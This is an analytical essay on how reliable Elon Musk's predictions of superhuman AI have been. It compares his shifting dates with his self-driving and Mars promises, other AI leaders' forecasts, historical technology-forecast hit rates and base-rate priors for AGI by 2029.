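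Some press reports change what Musk said. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he told The Economist that "AI compute" will exceed human intelligence, which is the hardware claim, but Nairametrics quotes him as saying "AI". Raj's opening sentence describes the August forecast as AI doing anything digital "that humans can", a lower standard than the one in the post. Mehta writes that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking". That was true from 2017 to 2024, but since then his predicted date for AI to beat any human has moved from 2025 to 2027 or 2028.

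### How fast the dates slip

A slip rate measures how far a predicted date is pushed later for each year that passes. At a rate of 0, the date stays fixed, and at a rate of 1, it is always the same number of years away.

Between 13 March 2024 and 31 August 2026, about 29 months, Musk's any-human date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027:

24 months ÷ 29 months ≈ 0.8.

The two claims differ because the August version covers only digital work. If the original covered more, its date has slipped further.

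For the all-humans claim, how fast Musk's predicted date has moved depends on what "by 2029" means. In July 2026, 28 months after the post, his date was about July 2031. If "by 2029" means by the end of that year, the date has moved 19 months, a rate of 0.7 months for each month that passed. If it means before 2029 begins, the date has moved 31 months, a rate of 1.1. His interviews avoid this ambiguity. He said "5 years" in April 2024 and "around five years" 27 months later, in July 2026, so the date also moved 27 months, a rate of 1.

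A constant slip rate can be converted into a waiting time. If a date is g months away and slips by r months every month, the gap closes by only 1 − r months each month, and the wait is

g ÷ (1 − r).

On 31 August 2026, the end of 2027 was 16 months away. If the predicted date kept slipping by 0.8 months for every month that passed, the wait would be 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 months, until the spring of 2033. The result depends heavily on the rate of slippage. At 0.5 the date would be the spring of 2029, at 0.9 it would be the end of 2039, and at 1 it would never arrive.

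The year 2033 is an illustration and a poor forecast, because it rests on two statements by one man and the date did not move steadily between them. Musk kept to the end of 2025 throughout 2024, then replaced it after the deadline had passed. In Davos he gave 2027 as the latest date, and in August he gave the end of 2027, so by that measure the date did not slip in those seven months. By contrast, the outer limit of 2028 in the September post gives a rate of 1.2 since March 2024.

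The rate also depends on the starting point. Since Musk's 2020 interview, his predicted date for AI smarter than any human has moved about 29 months later in 73 months, a rate of 0.4. The rate is negative if we start from 2017, because the date has moved earlier since then.

A slipping forecast date does not by itself prove bias. Suppose a forecaster believes that a breakthrough has the same chance of happening each month until it arrives. Each month without it leaves the expected wait unchanged, so an honest forecaster has to move the date back by a month every month, which is a slip rate of 1. The slip rate also covers only predictions that have not yet come true, because a forecaster whose event arrives on time has no reason to name another date.

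Musk's confidence in such early dates counts against him, but how much depends on what he meant by "probably" in March 2024. The word is compatible with both a 50% and a 90% chance of success within 21 months. Assuming the chance was the same every month, a 50% forecast implies a probability of about 38% of still waiting after 29 months, which would be unremarkable. A 90% forecast implies about 4%, and the long wait would then be strong evidence that he was overconfident.

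### Did the any-human claim for 2025 fail?

Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 was wrong. No AI at that point could have beaten leading specialists at nine tasks in ten across 20 fields. GPT-5, one of the best models of that year, scored far below a well-educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks such forecasts, also marks the claim as incorrect. Musk's remarks in Davos are stronger evidence than the website's verdict, because he had every reason to announce a success there but said instead that AI smarter than any human was still a year or two away.

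The claim failed even in mathematical reasoning, where AI was doing unusually well. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but several of the teenagers scored higher. A defender of the claim could point to the models' breadth of knowledge. By late 2025 the leading models had absorbed more law, medicine and chemistry than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they might well have beaten every individual in a written quiz that averaged scores over 20 such fields.

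The defender could also say that Musk was wrong only about the timing. The Riemann proof arrived less than 11 months after his deadline. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in it the next day. It adds that some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might solve it together by 2050. A reader who took from Musk's post only that AI would soon do astonishing things would have been less surprised by the proof than Tao or those forecasters.

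Musk's prediction was still wrong. He had said AI would surpass every person by a certain date, but this success came after that date, in one field, and a leading specialist worked on it throughout. The point about the direction of progress is fair, though, and should worry anyone who dismissed him entirely.

Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, disputes claims that it is close to human intelligence. He replied to Musk's November post that fully autonomous driving in all conditions still did not exist, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The objection does not apply to Musk's digital claim, which excludes physical work. It has some force against the original claim, though, because driving takes little strength or dexterity and a great deal of perception and judgement.

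### Self-driving cars and Mars

Musk's best-known promises with deadlines are also about self-driving. The table lists seven promises about cars and three about Mars, all from his interviews, presentations and calls with reporters or investors.

| Said in | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Teslas will have complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
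| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | End of 2020 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of full autonomy will be complete | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas will drive themselves more reliably than a person | End of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Tesla's self-driving software will be safer than a person | End of 2022 |
| July 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis will serve about half of the US population | End of 2025 |
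| June 2016 | SpaceX will launch people to Mars | 2024 |
| September 2017 | Two cargo ships will land on Mars | 2022 |
| December 2020 | People will land on Mars | About 2026 |

Nine of the ten deadlines have passed, and Musk missed all nine. He cannot meet the tenth, because the journey to Mars takes at least several months.

Ten misses out of ten is a poor record, but these are not a random sample. Journalists repeat Musk's failures and forget promises that he kept. A few of the ten also overlap, because most of the promises about cars depended on the same mistaken belief about self-driving software. He also qualified some of the Mars dates, calling the 2022 landing an aspiration.

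Several of Musk's projects did arrive, but late. Morris notes that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years after the date Musk had given. In 2011, SpaceX announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would launch in about 2013, but it flew in 2018. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. By then, its competitor Waymo had been selling driverless rides for years. Musk's AI forecasts are easier to meet in one respect, because they come true if any company succeeds, whereas his promises about cars depended on Tesla.

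Musk's dates for cars slipped at about the same rate as his dates for AI. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in January 2022 he expected software safer than a person within the year. The target moved five years in just over six, a rate of 0.8 years per year, though the two promises are not identical. His date for people on Mars moved from 2024 to 2029 between June 2016 and April 2024, a rate of 0.6. These figures make it a little more plausible that 0.8 reflects a habit of his, but they come from large engineering projects, which may be a poor guide to software.

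Technology leaders can also let a promise lapse without setting a new date. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness and that Mars was a means of doing so, according to Advanced Television.

### Other leaders' forecasts

Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human is the only forecast of this kind from a leading figure that has clearly passed its deadline. Others have given later or vaguer dates, or dates for narrower achievements.

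| Who | Said in | Forecast | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1999 and since | AI matches human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Missed as a general claim |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | AI is smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
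| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | August 2023 | AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years | August 2026 | Arguably met |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 | No latest date | Open |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months and nearly all of it in twelve | September 2025; March 2026 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
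| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | June 2025 | AI that can work out new insights is likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
| Sam Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | End of 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2025 and 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Alexandr Wang, head of Meta Superintelligence Labs | November 2026 | Superintelligence is very close | None | Has no deadline |

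Kurzweil has kept the same forecast date, 2029, for more than a quarter of a century. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by that year. The fixed date makes his forecast easy to judge, though not necessarily correct. People still argue about how to grade his older predictions.

Hinton told an audience in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but they still train and hire them. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He was wrong about the profession because reading scans is only one of the things a radiologist does. "Smarter" is hard to test for much the same reason.

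Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true also depends on what it covered. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic and at some of its customers, but across the industry programmers were still writing far more than 10% themselves. His forecast about conversation was more accurate, though nobody had agreed on a test, and a judge trying to expose the machine would be harder to convince than a casual user.

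Altman's forecast that AI would produce new insights came true by any ordinary reading. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's system had solved nine open Erdős problems on its own. The forecasts that fully or arguably succeeded were modest and concerned abilities that the forecaster's own laboratory was working on. The four forecasts that have come due, two of which failed, are far too few to establish a rule.

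Altman's statements about superintelligence are harder to reconcile. In September 2024 he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is the end of 2032. In February 2026 he spoke of early versions by the end of 2028. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by June his date for AI surpassing human intelligence was 2030, and that his rivals expected it sooner. The "early versions" he spoke of in February may be a lower bar. In September he told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but "now I think it may happen".

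Wang argues that AI already has enough raw intelligence to outperform people in every field but lacks context, practical know-how and the right technical set-up. He also considers AI research much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis and expects AI to automate it soon. He may be right, but he assumes that a proof and a research project differ mainly in difficulty. Software can check a proof at every step, while researchers often need weeks and expensive computing to learn whether an idea was any good.

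Most of these leaders say "could", "may" or "close" rather than giving a probability. Hassabis has given one, and so has Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast an even more extreme level of AI. Because they gave numbers, people will eventually be able to score their forecasts.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All the company heads in the table benefit when investors believe that their technology is about to become enormously powerful. Marcus (2026) makes this case against Musk in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September, two days after the "anything digital" post. He describes the post as the 2024 forecast with the date quietly pushed back. He argues that Musk's projections repeatedly err in the direction that raises his share prices, and that reporters pass them on without examining his record or motive. Marcus makes a similar complaint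 about the coverage of Altman, who said in 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could.

Musk's circumstances fit the argument. When he gave the Tangen interview, he was trying to raise billions for his AI company, xAI, at a valuation of $18 billion, according to Morris. SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, the same month he replied to Diamandis. The sale made him the first trillionaire, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being*.

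The timing of Musk's earlier forecasts is less clear evidence that financial incentives influenced them. His date moved from 2029 to 2025 after he founded xAI in 2023, as we would expect if they did. But ChatGPT had appeared a few months before that, and many people without any shares to sell also brought their dates forward. In 2020, after leaving OpenAI and before founding xAI, he was already predicting vastly superhuman AI in under five years. He did have another financial interest in AI at the time, because Tesla's share price already depended on AI for its cars.

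Marcus has repeatedly offered to bet against Musk's forecasts. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made the first offer, against his date of 2029 for AGI. In April 2024, Marcus offered $1 million against Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the August 2026 forecast. He says Musk answered neither of his million-dollar offers.

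Musk would have lost the 2024 bet, but his ignoring the offers is only weak evidence that he doubted his forecasts. Someone who believes a claim has a 90% chance of being true should expect to gain $800,000 from an even bet of $1 million, but a million dollars is only a millionth of a trillionaire's wealth, the equivalent of ten cents to someone with $100,000. Accepting would have gained Musk almost nothing and held him to written conditions, with an opponent who would publicise the result. That may be why he ignored the offers, and if so, it suggests that he prefers forecasts nobody can hold him to.

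Commercial interest is a reason to discount a forecast, but not to believe the opposite. If a chief executive would predict early superintelligence whatever the evidence, the prediction carries no information, and a listener should keep the probability she had before. Suppose instead that he would make the prediction 90% of the time if superintelligence were near and 60% of the time if it were not. A listener who began at 10% should move to about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show how little a predictable statement can change a listener's estimate. The writer Benjamin Todd, who has compared groups of forecasters, finds that company leaders' dates are among the earliest.

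The same leaders see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may know things that outside forecasters do not. For example, Alpöge hinted at the Riemann proof in a message to Amodei days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the problem to be solved in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes. So for a few days, at least one person at Anthropic knew that the public forecast was wrong by about nine years. Alpöge published the proof the day after the share sale, too late to raise the price that the first investors paid. That timing does not fit a simple theory of hype, though one case does not support a general rule about motives.

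An AI laboratory knows what its next model can do, and perhaps what the one after that will do, but it has no inside knowledge of 2029. Its staff may also assume that the pace of a good year will continue. Musk had full access to xAI's models in 2024, and his prediction for 2025 was still wrong.

Hinton's forecast helps to separate the influence of commercial interest from that of knowledge, because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and has since joined the call to prohibit superintelligence. His range of 5 to 20 years begins in 2028, close to the dates given by people who run AI companies. His range is much wider than theirs, and he said when he gave it that he had little confidence in it.

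Some leaders have recently argued against moving so fast, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. Altman's September interview covered the need to slow down frontier research, according to Heath's summary. Wang says that Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He also says that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has asked all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Musk has moved away from calling for a slowdown. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but by July 2026 he was telling The Economist that nobody could stop AI and that people might as well enjoy the ride. He expects humans to have lost control within ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), which is also hard to explain as an attempt to reassure customers.

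Warnings can also serve a company by making its product sound powerful, and a slowdown helps whoever is ahead or needs time to catch up. Zuckerberg's proposal would also favour a company with billions of users. Delaying a release is better evidence than a speech because it costs the company sales, but it shows only that the company worried about the model it had just built. Meta could have had good reasons to hold Muse back for months even if superintelligence were decades away.

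## How often technology predictions miss

Musk's own deadlines are too few, and overlap too much, to give a reliable base rate for the 2029 claim, and the rate from other forecasts depends heavily on which ones are used. Past predictions of human-level AI give a base rate of zero, because every one that has come due has failed. Technology forecasts that look less than ten years ahead have come true a little under 40% of the time, and for forecasts about computing the rate may be 80%.

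A good reference class resembles the case at hand in the ways that affect the outcome. For forecasts of superintelligence by 2029, it would contain dated predictions that people volunteered in public, about advances of similar size over a similar period. The cases must also have been chosen without regard to how they turned out. No class meets all these conditions, so it makes sense to calculate several base rates and find out why they differ.

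### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but no such machine existed by 1985.

A better-known prediction may be a misquotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot in California. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later insisted that he had been misquoted. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of what he believed, though it is good evidence of what a large magazine would print in 1970.

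Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their field. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, collected old and new public forecasts, and the median put human-level AI 30 years away. All six forecasts from before 1980 gave a shorter time. Six forecasts picked at random would all fall below the median less than 2% of the time. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years. He apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty, so the true median could be lower. That date has now passed too, though by much less than Simon's.

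The same gap appears in later decades. AI Impacts found that the dates in surveys are up to about two decades later than those in public statements by similar people. People with something exciting to say are more likely to say it in public, and Musk's forecast is a public statement.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study of predicted dates for human-level AI. It covered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave such a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

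Of the 95 dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. This fits an old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract funding but late enough that forecasters will retire before they can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence that forecasters prefer such dates. They found little support for the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan.

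Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predicted dates looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the date, and one of its labels was "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were "experts" in some rows and "non-experts" in others, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

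Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by occupation, and the groups differed. Grace reports that 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, leaving the 65 predictions described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to become AGI researchers.

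A second finding has a subtler flaw. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and the times they gave until AI were spread much like those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts replied that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010 six predictions have failed. Three of them are ten-year predictions, although these make up only a third of the total. If failed predictions resemble the full set, forecasters' habits must have changed over time.

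The same reasoning limits what we can infer from the zero base rate. Until somebody builds a human-level AI, every predicted arrival date that passes will be wrong, even if success is only a day away. The failures so far show that people have set dates too early, but not that the next date is too early as well.

Armstrong and Sotala offer a more useful distinction, between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress from steady work and money, such as the shrinking of computer chips, and people predict it fairly well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. Many forecasters work out when computers will match the speed of the brain and expect AI in that year. These forecasters treat AI as grind, usually without arguing that it needs no new insight.

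### Graded collections of technology forecasts

General technology forecasts are a better reference class in one respect, because some of them came true. The best-known set is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) covers forecasts that named a year for a particular event. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020, drawn from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel.

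| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | 33 | Average grade of "good prediction" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Dated technology events (Fye and colleagues) | 1 to 10 | The event happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Dated technology events (Fye and colleagues) | 11 or more | As above | 14% |
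| Military technology for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 20 to 30 | Ten army scientists judged that a tested system, a product on sale or a trial in the field existed somewhere; part marks allowed | 76% |

The two figures for long-range forecasts, 14% and 76%, differ mainly because the studies graded forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a hit only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated year. Under that rule, a 1996 forecast for 2020 is a miss if the device appears in 2005, because the window opens only around 2013. Kott and Perconti would count the same forecast as a hit. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early, so the misses include many technologies that arrived earlier than forecast.

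Fye and colleagues' rule would also give Musk's all-humans claim extra time. He made it almost six years before the end of 2029, so it would count as a success if such an AI appeared at any time between April 2028 and September 2031. The resolution criteria used here stop at the end of 2029, so a hit rate under Fye and colleagues' rule is not the probability that the claim will come true under these criteria.

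Kott and Perconti's figure is probably on the high side for bold forecasts. They left out statements too vague to grade, and many of the rest were modest, such as a prediction that a tank would fire laser-guided rounds. Some were also negative. One forecaster said that ground and air vehicles would *not* carry laser weapons by 2020, while others said that combat aircraft would, so one side had to be right. But the grading was also harsh in one way, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications, changing "It is possible, if research succeeds" to "will".

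A forecaster's hit rate depends on how daring the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by waiting for somebody to make a rash claim and betting against it. His record can't show whether a revolutionary technology is coming, because with this method he would never predict one until it was nearly certain.

Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that Kahn and Wiener's 45% is hard to judge because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. The judges rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business among the best, and those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

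Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. That could mean only that they found most of the items plausible. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the first 100 above that level. If they gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is

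0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. People without training in forecasting are overconfident too, but less so. When they claim to be 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80% of the time.

### Kurzweil's predictions and the quarrel over futurists

Kurzweil's record matters here because Musk was replying to his 2029 forecast. Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. This figure is based on 147 predictions, with 115 rated correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list of predictions that a supporter had cited for the claim and put the accuracy rate at 7%.

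Armstrong recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong to assess the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. They found the 2009 predictions roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, and more than half of the 2019 predictions plainly wrong. Other collections of predictions would lead us to expect this decline, since the second set looked twice as far ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they had thought seriously about technology like AI but were not famous just for having been right. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022), he judged their results to be somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", and concluded that forecasting the distant future might be worth attempting.

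Luu disagrees. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking cases that suited him. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave accuracy scores of 3% to the first part of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% to the business author Patrick Dixon. Other futurists' predictions were too vague to score. He objects to Karnofsky counting "weakly true" predictions as successes, because he considers a prediction false if it is not true as written.

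Whether a prediction counts as a miss can depend on who grades it. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's article on LessWrong disputed the mark. A man orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right unless by space travel he meant journeys that ordinary people could take.

Luu's grades for Steve Yegge, a software engineer who published nine predictions in 2004, illustrate how much lenient grading can raise a score. About half of the predictions came true as written, but Yegge would score seven or eight out of nine with credit for getting the direction of change right. Lenient grading measures whether a forecaster saw roughly what was coming. Strict grading is the relevant standard for a claim with written conditions and a deadline, and the famous futurists did badly under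 it. Their exact percentages are less reliable than this overall result, because Luu was the only grader.

Kurzweil overestimated gains in life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining lifespans would stop shrinking. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for this from 2011 to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15, or a slip rate of 1.2. He has not moved his 2029 date for human-level AI.

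### What accurate forecasts had in common

Short-range forecasts did better. In Fye and colleagues' study, the hit rate fell from 38% to 14% for forecasts more than ten years ahead, even though their rule allows a wider margin for longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts declined towards chance after about five years. The deadline for the all-humans claim is now just over three years away.

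Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The finding about timing is directly relevant to Musk's claim, because many people who reject 2029 accept that superintelligence is possible.

Forecasts about computing were the most accurate in three collections. Albright's judges accepted about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications, and less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues saw the same pattern for computers and robots but could not explain it. Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

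His explanation also shows why the 80% may not apply to superintelligence. Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts were of things that cheaper, faster computers would obviously make possible. Nobody knows which level of computing power, or of any other measured quantity, corresponds to "smarter than all humans combined". Forecasters can also misjudge the consequence of a trend they have identified correctly. Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would soon have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead.

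Luu puts most weight on detailed knowledge of the subject. Yegge worked in the industry he wrote about, and Microsoft's leaders correctly predicted much of how the internet would develop in their 1990s memos, including the threat web browsers posed to Windows. But Luu picked these forecasters from memory after all the futurists on his list had done badly, so he may have remembered them because they were right. Steve Ballmer also knew the industry, but while running Microsoft he wrongly said that there was "no chance" of the iPhone taking a significant share of the market.

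### Predictions that were too pessimistic

Ballmer expected too little, as had eminent scientists and inventors before him. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. A reactor was running in Chicago by December 1942. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

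Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anybody alive, but fission wasn't discovered until 1938. His case supports Armstrong and Sotala's view of insight. Experts have a good idea of what existing methods can do but little warning of new ones, so they can be confidently wrong just before a breakthrough.

Lists of failed predictions can't show whether sceptics or enthusiasts are wrong more often, because people choose the examples after the fact. Rutherford's remark makes sceptics look unreliable, while flying cars, cheap fusion power and Simon's machines do the same for enthusiasts. We remember Rutherford's remark because nuclear power arrived. Many equally firm dismissals were correct, but people rarely quote them because nothing happened afterwards. Enthusiasts' correct predictions are also easy to forget because they now sound obvious, such as one from 1967 that businesses would use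 computers.

Forecasters can exploit selective memory. Luu describes how a forecaster can make 500 predictions, wait until 20 come true and then advertise those 20. The forecaster appears gifted, although the hit rate is only 4%.

Collections like Kahn and Wiener's avoid part of the problem because they were written before the outcomes, but they contain only what somebody thought to predict. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 without being forecast, and they consider such omissions as serious as false alarms. A forecaster who names ten inventions and gets eight right scores 80%, even if she missed the most important one. We can therefore learn a good deal from published hit rates about how often enthusiasts are wrong, but almost nothing about how often sceptics are. This matters for AI because many forecasters have recently underestimated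 its progress.

### A base rate from seventy years of failure

Another approach is to look at how often the event itself has happened in the time available, rather than at anyone's predictions. Human-level AI has not appeared in the 70 years since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. The workshop's organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines their proposal as an early forecast.

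Tom Davidson developed the approach for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is a probability assigned before looking at detailed evidence. Davidson's are "semi-informative" because they use a few basic facts, such as when the field began, and ignore how AI systems work. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is stricter than most definitions and close to Musk's claim, which also compares AI with any human.

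The model treats each year as a trial that either succeeds or fails, as Epoch AI explains in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). The chance of success is the same in every trial, but nobody knows what it is, and each failure makes a low value more plausible. Let *p* be the chance that a forecaster would have given the first trial, *n* the number of failures since, and *m* the number of trials to come. The chance of at least one success in those *m* trials is

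m ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1).

The simplest version is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It starts from complete ignorance and sets *p* at one half. After 70 failures, the chance of success in 2027 is 1 in 72. If 2027 fails, the chance for 2028 is 1 in 73, and if that fails too, the chance for 2029 is 1 in 74. The chance that all three years fail is

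71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74,

or about 96%, which leaves about 4% for AGI by the end of 2029. The formula gives the same result, 3 ÷ (70 + 3 + 1).

Laplace's rule has an awkward implication. It gives the Dartmouth researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year, and it makes 70 years of failure a 1-in-71 event. Nobody should start from there, because people who attempt something extremely ambitious rarely succeed at once. Davidson compares AI with other fields of research that have set themselves very ambitious goals. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the sum becomes

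3 ÷ (70 + 3 + 299) = 3/372,

or about 0.8%. On this assumption 70 years without success had an 81% chance, so the model does not have to treat history as a freak. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 would give 1.7%, and 1 in 1,000 would give 0.3%.

The figure of 1 in 300 is a judgement, and not everyone accepts that it is meaningful. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on LessWrong called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. The objection is a fair warning against treating the figure as precise. But anyone who calls AGI by 2029 likely or unlikely implicitly assumes a starting chance, even if they refuse to choose one.

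Counting trials in calendar years causes a bigger problem, because it gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2027, when a large industry will be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If research produces AGI, a year with a thousand times as much research should count for more. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, measuring trials in researchers' working years and in computing power.

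For illustration, suppose that research effort has grown by 10% a year since 1957 and will keep doing so. If we take the effort of 1957 as one unit, the 70 years to 2026 add up to about 7,900 units, and the next three years will add another 2,600. Those three years would then contain as much research as

70 × 2,600 ÷ 7,900 ≈ 23

average years of the past seventy. We can put 23 in place of 3 and keep everything else the same:

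23 ÷ (70 + 23 + 299) = 23/392,

or about 6%, more than seven times the figure for calendar years. Growth of 5% a year would give 3%, and growth of 20% would give 12%. With Laplace's starting point, 10% growth would give about 24%, but that still assumes an even chance of success near the beginning.

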